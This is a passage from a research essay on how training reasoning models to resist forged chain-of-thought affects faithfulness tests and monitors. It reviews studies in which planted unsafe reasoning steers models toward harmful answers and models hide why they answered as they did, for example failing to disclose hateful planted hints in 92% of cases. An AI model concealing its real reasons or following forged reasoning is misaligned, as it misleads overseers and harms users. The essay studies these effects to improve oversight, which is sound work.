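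RECAP never alters the prompt, so when the prompt and the planted reasoning point to different responses, it rewards the one that fits the prompt. When reasoning is planted, the model therefore has an even stronger incentive to disregard it than in the top row of the table, but the prompts without planted reasoning do give the model a reason to use its own.

### The threshold and the phases of training

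The incentive does not fully determine what a model learns. Without any noise, both rules give perfect answers, yet the transformers learned to work from the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, because answering from the step takes one operation and answering from the prompt takes two. The bias also kept the transformers using the step at low levels of step noise, although switching to the prompt would have reduced the loss slightly.

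Above a critical level of step noise, replacing the step abruptly had little effect on the answers. That level depended on how noisy the prompts were. If language models behave similarly, a small proportion of forged reasoning might leave their dependence on the trace intact, while a larger proportion might remove it. Nobody has measured where such a threshold would lie for override training.

With 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, a single training run passed through several phases. The model learned the format within about 1,000 training steps. It then worked from the written step and reached about 90% accuracy. After that it entered the mixed mode, in which accuracy stayed flat and the model's uncertainty rose for a while, even though the loss kept falling. Finally, the model switched to working from the prompt, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

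During the uncertain phase, the model was in effect checking the step against the prompt, and its internal activity differed most between consistent and inconsistent chains. That difference shrank as the model came to rely on the prompt alone. A language model could likewise check its reasoning more partway through override training and still end up depending on it less.

The details are less stable than the overall pattern. A five-layer model moved to skip-step reasoning so quickly that the rise in uncertainty disappeared, but the rise returned when the researchers increased the modulus to 113. Changing the random seed changed the timing of the phases and sometimes the mode in which training ended.

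Wang and colleagues found that transformers tolerated more noise in a written step before they began to skip it when the step was much simpler than the prompt. They tested this with problems of the form (*a* + *b*) × *c* − *d*, modulo 29, where the written step does two operations and leaves one. In another test, they put the simpler expression first and the full problem second, and the model still worked from the simpler one, so its choice depended on how much work an expression saved rather than on its position.

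This agrees with Jia and Mu's finding that planted errors affect answers more on harder tasks. It also suggests that override training would weaken an answer's dependence on the trace most when the model can answer the prompt well without it. Plainly harmful requests are a likely example.

### RECAP's test with the whole trace replaced

Peng and colleagues ran an experiment on such requests that resembles replacing the arithmetic step. They replaced the entire reasoning trace with unsafe reasoning and added the marker that ends the trace, so the model had to start its response at once. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to the StrongREJECT requests, alongside the scores from the two milder conditions.

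| Model and training | Own trace | Forged start | Whole trace forged | Fall from own to forged trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary RL | 96.81 | 79.23 | 70.29 | 26.5 points |
| 8B, RECAP | 99.68 | 98.70 | 98.08 | 1.6 points |
| 14B, ordinary RL | 99.04 | 80.51 | 73.48 | 25.6 points |
| 14B, RECAP | 99.04 | 98.08 | 96.49 | 2.6 points |

This is a clear success for security. Even when an attacker controlled every word of the trace, the 8B model responded unsafely to only 6 of the 313 requests and the 14B model to 11, compared with 93 and 83 after ordinary training.

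The same result is less welcome for oversight. Under ordinary training, replacing the model's own trace with an unsafe one lowered safety by about 26 points, so the trace substantially influenced the response. Under RECAP, the same replacement lowered safety by only about 2 points, so anyone who read the forged trace and predicted a harmful response would almost always have been wrong. On these prompts, the trace has less influence on the response, and the request itself probably determines the response, as in skip-step reasoning.

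Ordinary training had already made answers somewhat independent of the reasoning, since those models gave safe responses to at least 70% of the requests even when the trace was entirely unsafe. RECAP increased this independence much further.

When only the start of the trace is forged, the model can still write a correction before it responds. Forging the whole trace removes that chance, which lowered the ordinary models' scores by 9 and 7 points but the RECAP models' scores by only 0.6 and 1.6. The RECAP models do reconsider when they can continue the trace, often late. In 68.9% of cases, their first self-reflection came after the first quarter of the text they wrote themselves. Yet they seldom needed that text to reach a safe response. Their scores were so close to 100 that the text could not have helped much more, but it might on harder requests.

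The result has other possible explanations. The response could run to thousands of tokens, and the model was free to reason there, so it may have rejected the forged plan in the response itself. The unsafe trace may also have made the response safer by making the danger of the request more obvious. In that case the model would have used the trace as evidence without obeying it.

A further control would help separate these possibilities. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that researchers who corrupt reasoning should also measure how well the model answers from the question alone. If it does equally well without reasoning, its resistance to corrupted reasoning reveals little about how it uses a trace when it needs one. For RECAP, this would mean giving the models an empty trace. A similar safety score would indicate that they were answering from the request, while a clearly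 lower one would mean the unsafe trace was itself helping them refuse. It would also help to plant unsafe reasoning after harmless requests and see whether the models refuse those too.

### Room for a correction

The arithmetic model writes its answer immediately after the corrupted step, so it can follow or bypass the step but cannot correct it in writing first. A model in RECAP's training can write a correction, and its response can then depend on that correction. The arithmetic study therefore probably overstates the pressure on models to bypass their reasoning.

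But models that have the chance to correct an error in their reasoning often don't. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 55% to 78% of cases on school mathematics problems, the models gave the right final answer even though the trace left the error uncorrected and ended in a wrong conclusion. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected its trace in 42.7% of cases and recovered only in the final answer in 20.1%.

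A model can disregard a planted error in its reasoning trace and still depend on the text around it. To test whether the DeepSeek models had ignored the corrupted trace and solved the problem again in the response, Phan and colleagues hid the question, so that the models had only the trace to work from. Some still gave correct final answers after wrong reasoning, which they must have reconstructed from other parts of the trace. The same may be true of models after override training, so resistance to one forged passage doesn't show that the whole trace has lost its influence.

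The models almost never recovered this way from their own errors. When their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was usually wrong too, and unprompted recoveries made up at most 1.9% of all cases. Planted errors can therefore make answers look less dependent on the reasoning than they are in ordinary use.

### Reinforcement learning instead of imitation

Wang and colleagues trained their transformers to imitate fixed examples, including the corrupted steps. RECAP uses reinforcement learning, so its model, unlike the arithmetic model, can change how it reasons to earn more reward.

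Reinforcement learning does not, however, guarantee that answers depend on reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answer. They cut each reasoning trace short at successive points, made the model answer from what remained, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. This measure of dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training. On 18 tasks it ended below 0.1, which means most of the trace made little difference to the answer.

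None of this training involved forged reasoning. On the tasks where answers depended least on the reasoning after training, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Answers reliably became more dependent on the reasoning only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues tested small models not previously trained as reasoning models, so the proportions may differ for the models used in RECAP.

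*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a very simple transformer has to follow a path through a network of points and cannot find the end without writing intermediate steps. It proves that rewarding only the final answer leads the transformer to learn the step-by-step method, provided that training includes enough short paths. This result fits the complexity gap in the arithmetic study and supports the idea that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's dependence on its written reasoning when the task requires it, and weaken that dependence when it doesn't.

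Rewards can also train a model to depend more on its reasoning, the opposite of override training. In one experiment, *CRoS* (2026) rewarded a model for changing its answer when errors were inserted into its reasoning. Afterwards, 12% of its traces on a number puzzle contained self-correction, compared with 18% under a reward for correct answers alone. The result concerns one puzzle, but it suggests that the tension between depending on reasoning and recovering from errors in it is not limited to imitation learning.

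The failed-start experiment of Kim and colleagues is the closest real counterpart to the arithmetic study. Although it used reinforcement learning and left the model room to correct itself, dependence on a correct start still weakened. Some dependence remained, so the outcome was much milder than skip-step reasoning.

### Refusal as a special case

Refusing a harmful request may need less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, because the request itself often contains enough information to decide. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports evidence of this. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, an internal signal associated with refusal stayed about as high during the reasoning as in safer models, then dropped abruptly in the last few tokens before the response. The models had detected that the request was harmful but complied anyway. RECAP may simply teach a model to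 act on that signal whatever the trace contains, a shortcut that isn't available for a difficult mathematics problem.

Even so, refusal did depend on the trace in the model that RECAP's 8B version started from. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models, including this one, on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, with five traces per prompt and five responses per trace. For a given prompt, responses from the same trace varied much less than responses from different traces.

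They then examined 32 prompts for which the choice of trace clearly decided the outcome. In the 8B model, the first sentence of the trace was often enough to decide it. On a request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 attempts when the trace began by saying that "someone" was asking it the question, but almost always complied when the trace began with the model itself "trying to figure out" how someone might do it.

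This dependence was a weakness because a trivial change of wording could produce a harmful response, but it also made the trace a good guide to what the model would do. RECAP's later scores suggest that the training removed much of the trace's influence on the answer along with the weakness. The comparison is rough because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these 32 prompts for how much the trace mattered.

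Some harmful requests do require reasoning. In an example from Peng and colleagues, unusual characters disguise a request for designs of a gun part. The RECAP model roughly decodes the characters, reasons that supplying the files could be illegal, and refuses. The model trained without forgeries also decodes the request but continues towards helping. In such cases, the response may still depend on the trace. Replacing the trace in a set of disguised requests would test this, whereas StrongREJECT mostly tests requests that are plainly harmful.

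### How dependence varies along a trace

The effect of changing a trace also depends on where the change falls, even without override training. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this in three instruction-following models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were matching brackets, applying chains of logical rules and solving school mathematics problems. The researchers altered one step, removed everything after it and measured the loss of confidence in the right answer:

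loss = 100 × (*m*_clean − *m*_altered) / |*m*_clean|

Here *m* is the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the best wrong one. A loss of 0 means the alteration had no effect, and a loss of 100 means it eliminated the whole margin. A negative loss means the model became more confident in the right answer after the alteration.

Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest average loss the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little. However, the positions they list range from about 63% to 100%, and in two of the nine combinations of model and task the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to assess. They also give the length of the mathematics chains as six steps in one place and eight in another.

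They acknowledge that the method also removes everything after the altered step, so a small drop in accuracy from altering a late step may mean only that earlier steps had already settled the answer. In Garcia's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, corrupting the last third of a mathematics solution lowered accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia removed just the sentence stating the final answer, the same corruption lowered it by only 4. A step can therefore seem important because it contains the answer, even if the model did the calculation elsewhere.

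Jia and Mu let the model continue after the altered step and found that steps near the beginning of the chain had the most influence. Errors a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three quarters. The decline is partly because a late error has fewer remaining steps to affect. The two studies differ on where influence peaks, but neither supports treating all parts of a chain as equally important.

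A model without override training can also perform very well while depending little on its reasoning. On the logic task, Gemma-2-9B got 99.0% of answers right, but its average loss was −52.5, so altering and shortening its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. A similar loss after override training would therefore not show that the training caused it.

RECAP inserts its forged reasoning at the beginning of the trace, where Jia and Mu found the most influence and where the 8B model often decided whether to refuse. The 500-word training prefills are also longer than the trained 14B model's average trace on StrongREJECT requests, which is 262 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A fair comparison before and after training would therefore alter the opening, middle and end of each trace separately, because a single average could hide a large drop in the answer's dependence on the opening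 if its dependence on the rest changed little.

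## How faithfulness tests score a model that rejects planted errors

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting an error in a model's chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If the model rejects the error, as override training teaches it to do, its answer stays the same and the test scores it as less faithful, even if its chain of thought explains why it rejected the error.

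### Altering a step and checking the answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a version of the test that several later studies build on. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer questions from eight multiple-choice tests, using roughly four sentences of reasoning each time. A second model rewrote one of those sentences to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there and gave an answer. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The second model changed the 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

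The score for each test runs from 0, if the mistake never changes the answer, to 1, if it always does. It was 0.52 for algebra problems and 0.07 for easy science questions, which the model answered equally well without any reasoning. When a mistake changes the answer, Lanham and colleagues conclude that the model is probably not ignoring its reasoning. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning, because a model that corrects the mistake also keeps its answer. But every unchanged answer is scored as a sign that the reasoning made no difference.

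Corrections of planted mistakes probably had little effect on the scores of the model Lanham and colleagues used. They also ran a test with no planted mistake, in which they cut the trace short and made the model answer at once. Frequent corrections would have lowered the planted-mistake scores, but those scores were higher than the cut-short scores on all eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues warn that none of their tests is conclusive alone.

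### The log-probability version

A changed answer is a crude signal, because a step can make an answer less likely without changing it. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use a finer measure as part of a method for training models to depend more on their reasoning. They replace step *i* with an irrelevant fact in the same style, let the model write the rest of the trace again, and calculate:

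*s*ᵢ = log *p*(*a* | *q*, original trace) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, altered trace)

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the model's original answer, and the altered trace includes everything the model wrote after the replaced step. If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is log 3, about 1.10. If the model rejects the irrelevant fact and the probability only falls to 0.88, the score is about 0.02, which a model that never used the step could also get.

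Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge this overlap when they choose their training data. They drop altered traces that score below 0.5 because the model has typically either ignored the replaced step or corrected itself. Both kinds of trace are equally useless for their purposes, but evaluating an override-trained model depends on telling them apart.

Their results also show how much the choice of test matters. Before LIFT training, the version of Qwen3-8B they used for comparison scored 0.58 on school mathematics when they replaced a step, and 3.47 when they removed the step and everything after it. The original answer became about 1.8 times less likely on average in the first case and about 32 times less likely in the second. The model clearly needed its reasoning, since it solved 90% of the problems with it and 17% without. Some of the gap arises because cutting the trace removes more text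 than replacing one step does. But the model can also work its way back to the answer after a replacement, and a low score then reflects that recovery.

### Two kinds of recovery behind one number

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) pointed out that when a model reaches the right answer after a planted error, this isn't evidence of unfaithfulness if the model announces the error and gives a plausible repair. Researchers had generally taken a right answer after a planted error as a sign of unfaithfulness.

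One study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on math word problems, changing a number in the trace by 1 or 101. All three models recovered more often from the larger error. With the larger error, GPT-4 more often stated its correction in the trace and less often corrected the error silently. In Claude 3 Opus, silent corrections rose sharply while stated ones fell slightly. A test that counts only unchanged answers would have recorded both models as depending less on the trace, although GPT-4's traces had become more informative about the error and Claude's had not.

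### Stance consistency and causal influence in RFEval

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) scores models partly on whether they explain their corrections. The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven subjects: code, mathematics, logic, tables, biomedical abstracts, law and the review of scientific papers. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led to a particular wrong answer, and GPT-5 screened out the weaker examples. Han and colleagues ran 12 open reasoning models on every item twice, once normally and once with the flawed reasoning at the start of the trace.

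The scoring depends on the "stance" of each piece of text, which is the answer it supports. The o3 model reads the planted reasoning, the model's own reasoning, any explanation in the response and the final answer, and assigns a stance to each. It also records whether each piece points out a specific flaw in the one before it. Leaving out the optional explanation, the notation is:

- *r* and *a* are the model's reasoning and answer in the normal run.
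- *p* is the planted reasoning.
- *r*′ and *a*′ are the reasoning and answer that the model writes after *p*.
- *S*(·) is the stance of a piece of text.

A run is stance-consistent if every change of stance from one piece to the next comes with an explanation of what was wrong. Han and colleagues write this as χ = 1 and check it for the normal run, from *r* to *a*, and for the planted run, from *p* to *r*′ to *a*′. Causal influence, κ, compares the two runs:

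κ = 1 if *S*(*r*′) ≠ *S*(*r*) or *S*(*a*′) ≠ *S*(*a*), and 0 otherwise

The model counts as faithful on an item only if both runs are consistent and κ = 1:

RF = χ(normal run) × χ(planted run) × κ

The tests score only pairs where the planted reasoning disagrees with the model's normal reasoning (*S*(*p*) ≠ *S*(*r*)). If the two agreed, an unchanged stance wouldn't show whether the model had followed the planted reasoning.

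By this measure, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models did not consistently score higher. The larger Qwen3 model scored well above the smaller one, but OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model scored below its 20-billion-parameter version.

Scores were lowest in code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest in law (70.2%). Han and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to models correcting errors, often without saying so. A solution in code or mathematics can't work until a local error is fixed, whereas a legal argument can continue coherently from a doubtful premise. The planted reasoning was also weaker in code and mathematics. Human reviewers accepted it as valid in 13 of 20 judgments for code and 15 of 20 for mathematics, compared with at least 19 of 20 in the other subjects.

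### One case through the formulas

For example, a question might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and travels for 95 minutes, with options A (16:15) and B (16:05). In the normal run, the model reasons to A and answers A. The planted reasoning claims that 95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, which leads to B. The model writes that 95 minutes is actually 1 hour 35 minutes, returns to A and answers A.

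The normal run is consistent because its reasoning and answer agree. The planted run moves from B to A, but it is also consistent because the model identifies the flaw. For causal influence, *S*(*r*), *S*(*r*′), *S*(*a*) and *S*(*a*′) are all A, so κ = 0. The result is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the case counts as unfaithful.

The same formulas give the following scores for other responses to the same forgery, with the normal run unchanged.

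| Response to the forged reasoning for B | Stance of *r*′ | Stance of *a*′ | χ (planted run) | κ | RF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it and answers B | B | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the flaw in the trace and answers A | A | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to A in the trace without comment | A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons to B, then answers A without comment | B | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reasons to B, then names the flaw in the response and answers A | B | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

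A model that accepts the planted error gets full marks. A model that states a correction earns a point if it does so after the trace ends, but not if it does so within the trace, where the correction would be more useful to a monitor. When there are more than two options, a model can also earn a point by identifying the error and switching to a third answer. The ideal result of override training, in which the model identifies the error in its trace and returns to the answer it would have given without it, earns no points.

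The formulas also imply, though Han and colleagues do not mention it, that in every pair that fails on causal influence alone, the model rejected the planted reasoning and named its flaw. The planted reasoning always disagrees with the normal reasoning, so κ = 0 means that the model left the planted stance as soon as it resumed the trace. If the planted run is also consistent, the model must have named the flaw.

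κ measures only changes of stance. A model that refutes the planted step has clearly responded to it, but κ does not count that response if the model's conclusion stays the same. Requiring some visible effect is still reasonable, because a model that gives the same response with or without the planted text may not be reading it.

### How the appendices treat a justified rejection

The appendices repeat the formula without an exception for justified rejections. They also include the evaluator's output for one such rejection, on a mathematics problem about a minimum distance. An Nvidia model first answers 4, which is option A. The planted reasoning gives 16, option C. The model rejects this answer with the explanation that "the question asks for the shortest distance, not the square of it", and returns to A. The evaluator correctly records that the model identified the flaw. Han and colleagues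 do not print the final score, but their formula gives zero.

Faithfulness seems to have a different intended meaning in one appendix, which presents a response by Magistral-Small as an example of faithful self-correction. The planted reasoning includes the claim that a confession made outside police custody is inadmissible, and the model rejects this and settles on involuntary confessions instead. Under the formula, the response counts as faithful only if the evaluator found a different stance in the normal run or while the model was still wavering. The appendix doesn't show the normal run.

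Han and colleagues come closest to discussing the issue in their appendices, where they report a small test of two commercial models on the mathematics items. They could not insert text into these models' reasoning, so they placed it in an earlier turn of the conversation and asked the models to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%. They explain that GPT-5.1 often treated the planted reasoning as someone else's and criticised it. They call this response factually correct but contrary to the assumption that the model reasons from the planted premise, and they leave both results out of the main comparison. Their explanation fits the figures poorly, because κ would have been low if GPT-5.1 had often criticised the error and returned to its original answer, but it was 0.967.

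### The post-training comparison

The RFEval result most relevant to override training comes from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, Xiaomi's MiMo and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. Han and colleagues compared versions of each that were trained differently after their initial training on large amounts of text. One of these methods, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate example outputs. The table gives the percentage of faithful outputs and, in brackets, the share of items on which the planted reasoning disagreed with the model's own.

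| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33 (0.69) | 65.87 (0.42) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05 (0.74) | 61.38 (0.70) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74 (0.54) | not tested |
| Both | 46.32 (0.72) | 50.93 (0.73) |

Adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 13.7 points in MiMo and 10.5 in Olmo. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, which usually depends mainly on the format and the final answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write a whole coherent text.

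Neither model family received override training, so the result concerns ordinary reinforcement learning. It is relevant to RECAP because RECAP's reward also does not depend on the trace. Each figure comes from roughly 5,000 scored pairs, so the drops are too large to be explained by the choice of items. But each comparison uses only one released model per training stage. The MiMo model trained only with reinforcement learning also scored almost as well as its base model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the drop in MiMo.

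### How much of the drop the scoring could explain

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may teach a model to spot errors. If the trained models pointed out planted errors more often and returned to their own answers, their faithfulness scores would fall even though their traces had become more honest.

The breakdown of failures makes this a serious possibility for MiMo. The version with both kinds of training failed on 53.7% of pairs. Han and colleagues class 69.3% of those failures as a lack of causal influence, which is about 37% of all pairs and far more than the 13.7-point drop. In the version trained only with reinforcement learning, the same category covers about 16% of all pairs. Inconsistency after the planted reasoning was less common in the version with both kinds of training, at about 15% of pairs against 22%. The causal-influence category therefore accounts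 for the whole difference in score between the two versions.

If that category contains only pairs that fail on causal influence but pass on consistency, they are all stated corrections. Counting them as faithful would raise the version with both kinds of training to about 84% and the other to about 75%, reversing their order. But Han and colleagues do not say where they put pairs that fail on both. If those pairs are in the causal-influence category, it also includes silent corrections, and the adjusted scores would be lower. Han and colleagues' interpretation of the category, that the reasoning shifts while the answer stays the same, contradicts their own definition, under which a shift in the reasoning is enough to make κ = 1.

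The uncertainty extends to code and mathematics. The causal-influence category contains 51% of failures in code and 54% in mathematics, or about 39% of all scored pairs in each subject. The low scores may therefore reflect many corrections that the model stated, as well as ones it made silently. MiMo with both kinds of training scored only 7.1% in mathematics, although its normal reasoning disagreed with the planted error on 97% of items.

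Other evidence in the paper suggests that the scoring problem does not fully explain the drop in scores. Han and colleagues describe explicit self-correction as "relatively rare" in their data. They give no count, but if the description holds for MiMo and Olmo, stated corrections cannot account for a drop of 10 to 14 points. Across the benchmark, inconsistency after the planted reasoning was the most common failure for nine of the 12 models. Those failures contain an unexplained change of stance, so they would still count as failures if the test gave credit for stated corrections.

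The relation between accuracy and faithfulness is also evidence against a large effect. A model that rejects the planted error tends to answer correctly and score zero on faithfulness, while a model that accepts it answers incorrectly and scores one. If stated corrections drove the results, accuracy and faithfulness should be negatively correlated. After adjustment for model and subject, the correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper doesn't make clear whether the accuracy figures come from the normal runs. If they do, this evidence is weaker than it looks.

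Han and colleagues also tested their explanation of the drop. They applied a common reward for reasoning steps to outputs from four DeepSeek models and found an average reward of 0.628 for consistent outputs and 0.671 for inconsistent ones. Such a reward does not penalize inconsistency, so a real decline is plausible. But the test used other models and did not show that training on the reward produced any inconsistency.

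The paper doesn't break down failures for the versions with supervised fine-tuning alone, or for any version of Olmo, so stated corrections could explain most of the drop or very little of it. A table of χ against κ for each version would show how much they explain, and the code and dataset are public.

### What a fair test must report

In this invented example, two models trained to override their own chain of thought keep their original answer after 95% of planted errors, but only one of them checks its reasoning for mistakes.

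| Measurement | Critical reader | Model that ignores its trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes after a planted error | 5% | 5% |
| Answer changes when its own trace is cut short | 60% | 4% |
| Rejections that name the flaw | 90% | 3% |

Researchers therefore need to report dependence on the model's own reasoning separately, and to measure it without planting errors. They can cut an unaltered trace short, as Lanham and colleagues did, or replace the whole trace with three dots, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does in one of its tests. The dots contain no false claim for the model to refute, but it can still keep its answer by solving the problem unaided. Researchers can also compare responses across several traces that the model wrote itself, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did for refusals, which requires no alteration. The questions have to be hard enough that the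 model does worse without reasoning.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether steps influence later steps and whether the finished reasoning determines the answer. Override training could weaken the link between a planted step and the steps after it while leaving the link between the trace's conclusion and the answer intact, which would be good for both security and oversight.

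Researchers should report how often a model rejects planted errors alongside its accuracy on the same questions with nothing planted. They also need a control in which the planted reasoning is sound, because a model that rejects everything would otherwise look ideal. Kim and colleagues' models, for example, gained less from correct starts after training on failed ones. A change in a faithfulness measure after training may also partly reflect a change in accuracy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) audited a benchmark with 1,303 labelled traces and found that knowing only whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces better than any of the automatic measures based on the traces.

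Finally, researchers need to report how many of its rejections the model explains in the trace. This figure is the hardest to automate. Yee and colleagues could not build an accurate AI pipeline for labelling recoveries, so they labelled them by hand, and Jia and Mu's results varied widely with the wording of the judge's instructions. RFEval's evaluator did better. It matched human judgments 93.8% of the time on whether a model had identified a flaw, and it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

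If a model has already settled on its answer from the prompt, the correction it writes may have no effect on that answer. Researchers could test this by cutting off the chain of thought just before the correction, and again just after it, and making the model answer each time. If the model gives the answer that follows from the planted error at the earlier cut and the right answer at the later one, the correction changed the answer. If it gives the right answer at both, it didn't need the written correction.

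## Whether corrections are stated and what a monitor can still detect

Researchers can cut a trace short or rerun the model to find out whether a written correction changed the answer. A monitor that watches a model at work usually can't do this, and has to use the prompt, the trace and perhaps the answer to judge whether something has gone wrong. If the trace contains a forged passage, the monitor's judgment depends heavily on whether the model writes down why it departed from that passage.

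### What a stated correction gives a monitor

Suppose a company uses a model to approve invoices. An attacker plants a sentence in the trace claiming that the supplier's new bank details have already been verified, and the model rejects the invoice anyway. If the trace continues "but nothing in the file shows that anyone verified them", the monitor can check that statement against the file. The statement also shows which sentence the model distrusted, so the company can find out how that sentence got there.

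If the model doesn't state its correction, the reasoning in the trace favours payment but the model refuses to pay. A monitor can detect this contradiction but can't tell why the model refused. The model may have noticed that the account number had changed, or it may reject every invoice from the same country. Either would produce the right decision this time, but only the first is a reason to trust the model with the next invoice.

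Silent corrections also weaken a warning sign, because a mismatch between trace and answer can be a clue that a model is hiding its real reasons. If ten of 1,000 traces hide a bad motive and end in a mismatch, and ten others have harmless mismatches, half the alarms from a monitor that flags every mismatch are real. If override training raises the number of harmless mismatches to 90, only one alarm in ten is real, even though the model is no more dishonest than before. This would happen only if the habit of correcting silently spread from forged passages to the model's own mistakes, which is plausible because models already correct some of those silently.

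RECAP's reward gives a correction the same credit whether or not the model states it, and RFEval found many unexplained changes of stance in models without override training. No published study compares models before and after override training, so the evidence on what a monitor might no longer detect comes from other models and other kinds of training.

### What models admit about planted reasoning

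Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether models disclose the influence of reasoning inserted into their traces. They wrote 50 requests for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that models almost always include. They inserted a hint in the trace to leave that item out. "Extreme" hints gave a hateful reason, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. "Plausible" hints gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Each of three open models answered every request 100 times with an extreme hint, 100 times with a plausible hint and 100 times with no hint, for a total of 45,000 lists.

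The researchers then asked why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The table shows average percentages.

| Model | Item kept, no hint | Item kept, extreme hint | Item kept, plausible hint | Extreme hint disclosed | Plausible hint disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
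| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The hints strongly affected the lists, but the models failed to acknowledge extreme hints in 92% of cases on average. They usually gave a respectable reason instead, such as having favoured scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century.

Hao and colleagues say in one place that they ask the follow-up question only if the model has dropped the item, and in another that they ask it after all 30,000 lists written with a hint. If the rates cover all the lists, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed plausible hints in up to 63% of the cases where it followed them, not 35%. The rates for extreme hints would barely change.

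Their definition of disclosure also fits forged reasoning poorly. If a model replied "my reasoning contained an instruction that I didn't write", that would be true, but it apparently wouldn't count as disclosure, because the model has to present the reason as its own. A model trained to doubt its reasoning might give that reply more often.

The study measures only what models say afterwards, and anyone who read the original traces would have seen the hateful hint. The result is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of why it answered as it did, but it doesn't show that monitors of traces would fail. In a preliminary experiment, Guan and colleagues found that follow-up questions substantially improved monitorability in many of their tests. Their monitor read the new trace that the model wrote in response to the question, whereas Hao and colleagues judged only the explanation.

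Models acknowledged one kind of planted text somewhat more often in Yang, Wu and colleagues' *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Six open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics. The researchers added one of eight misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion, metadata or a wrong answer already filled in. Their "robustness" score multiplies the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer by the share on which it mentions the cue.

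Qwen3-14B scored 14.85% for the prefilled wrong answer and 6.18% for a user's suggestion. The prefilled answer had the highest score of the eight cues in four of the six models. A second score, for following a cue without mentioning it, averaged 11.7% for prefilled answers and 19.9% across all cues. Yang and colleagues suggest that models reflect on what looks like their own earlier mistake more easily than they resist an outside cue.

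Acknowledgement was still uncommon. The study's other scores imply that Qwen3-14B kept its own answer on at least 64% of the questions with a prefilled answer, so it mentioned the prefilled answer on at most about 23% of them. Because the robustness score multiplies these two overall rates, it doesn't show how often the model kept its own answer and mentioned the prefilled one in the same response. Yang and colleagues describe all eight cues as part of the prompt, so a prefilled answer is not quite the same as forged reasoning in a trace.

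A monitor can also wrongly flag an honest trace. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, and it often raised an alarm when the model had resisted the cue. They score these false alarms by multiplying the share of responses flagged by the share of answers kept, which gave an average of 54.7% for Qwen3-14B. They suspect the monitor reacted to details such as the mention of a cue and missed that the model had rejected it. Mentions were too rare to explain most of the alarms. But to the extent that this explanation is right, a model that writes out its corrections would set off more false alarms than one that corrects itself silently, and developers would need a monitor that can recognise a rejection.

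### How OpenAI tests monitorability

Guan and colleagues built a set of evaluations that could measure the effect of override training without any forged reasoning. They use three types of test:

- Intervention tests add something to the model's input, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer.
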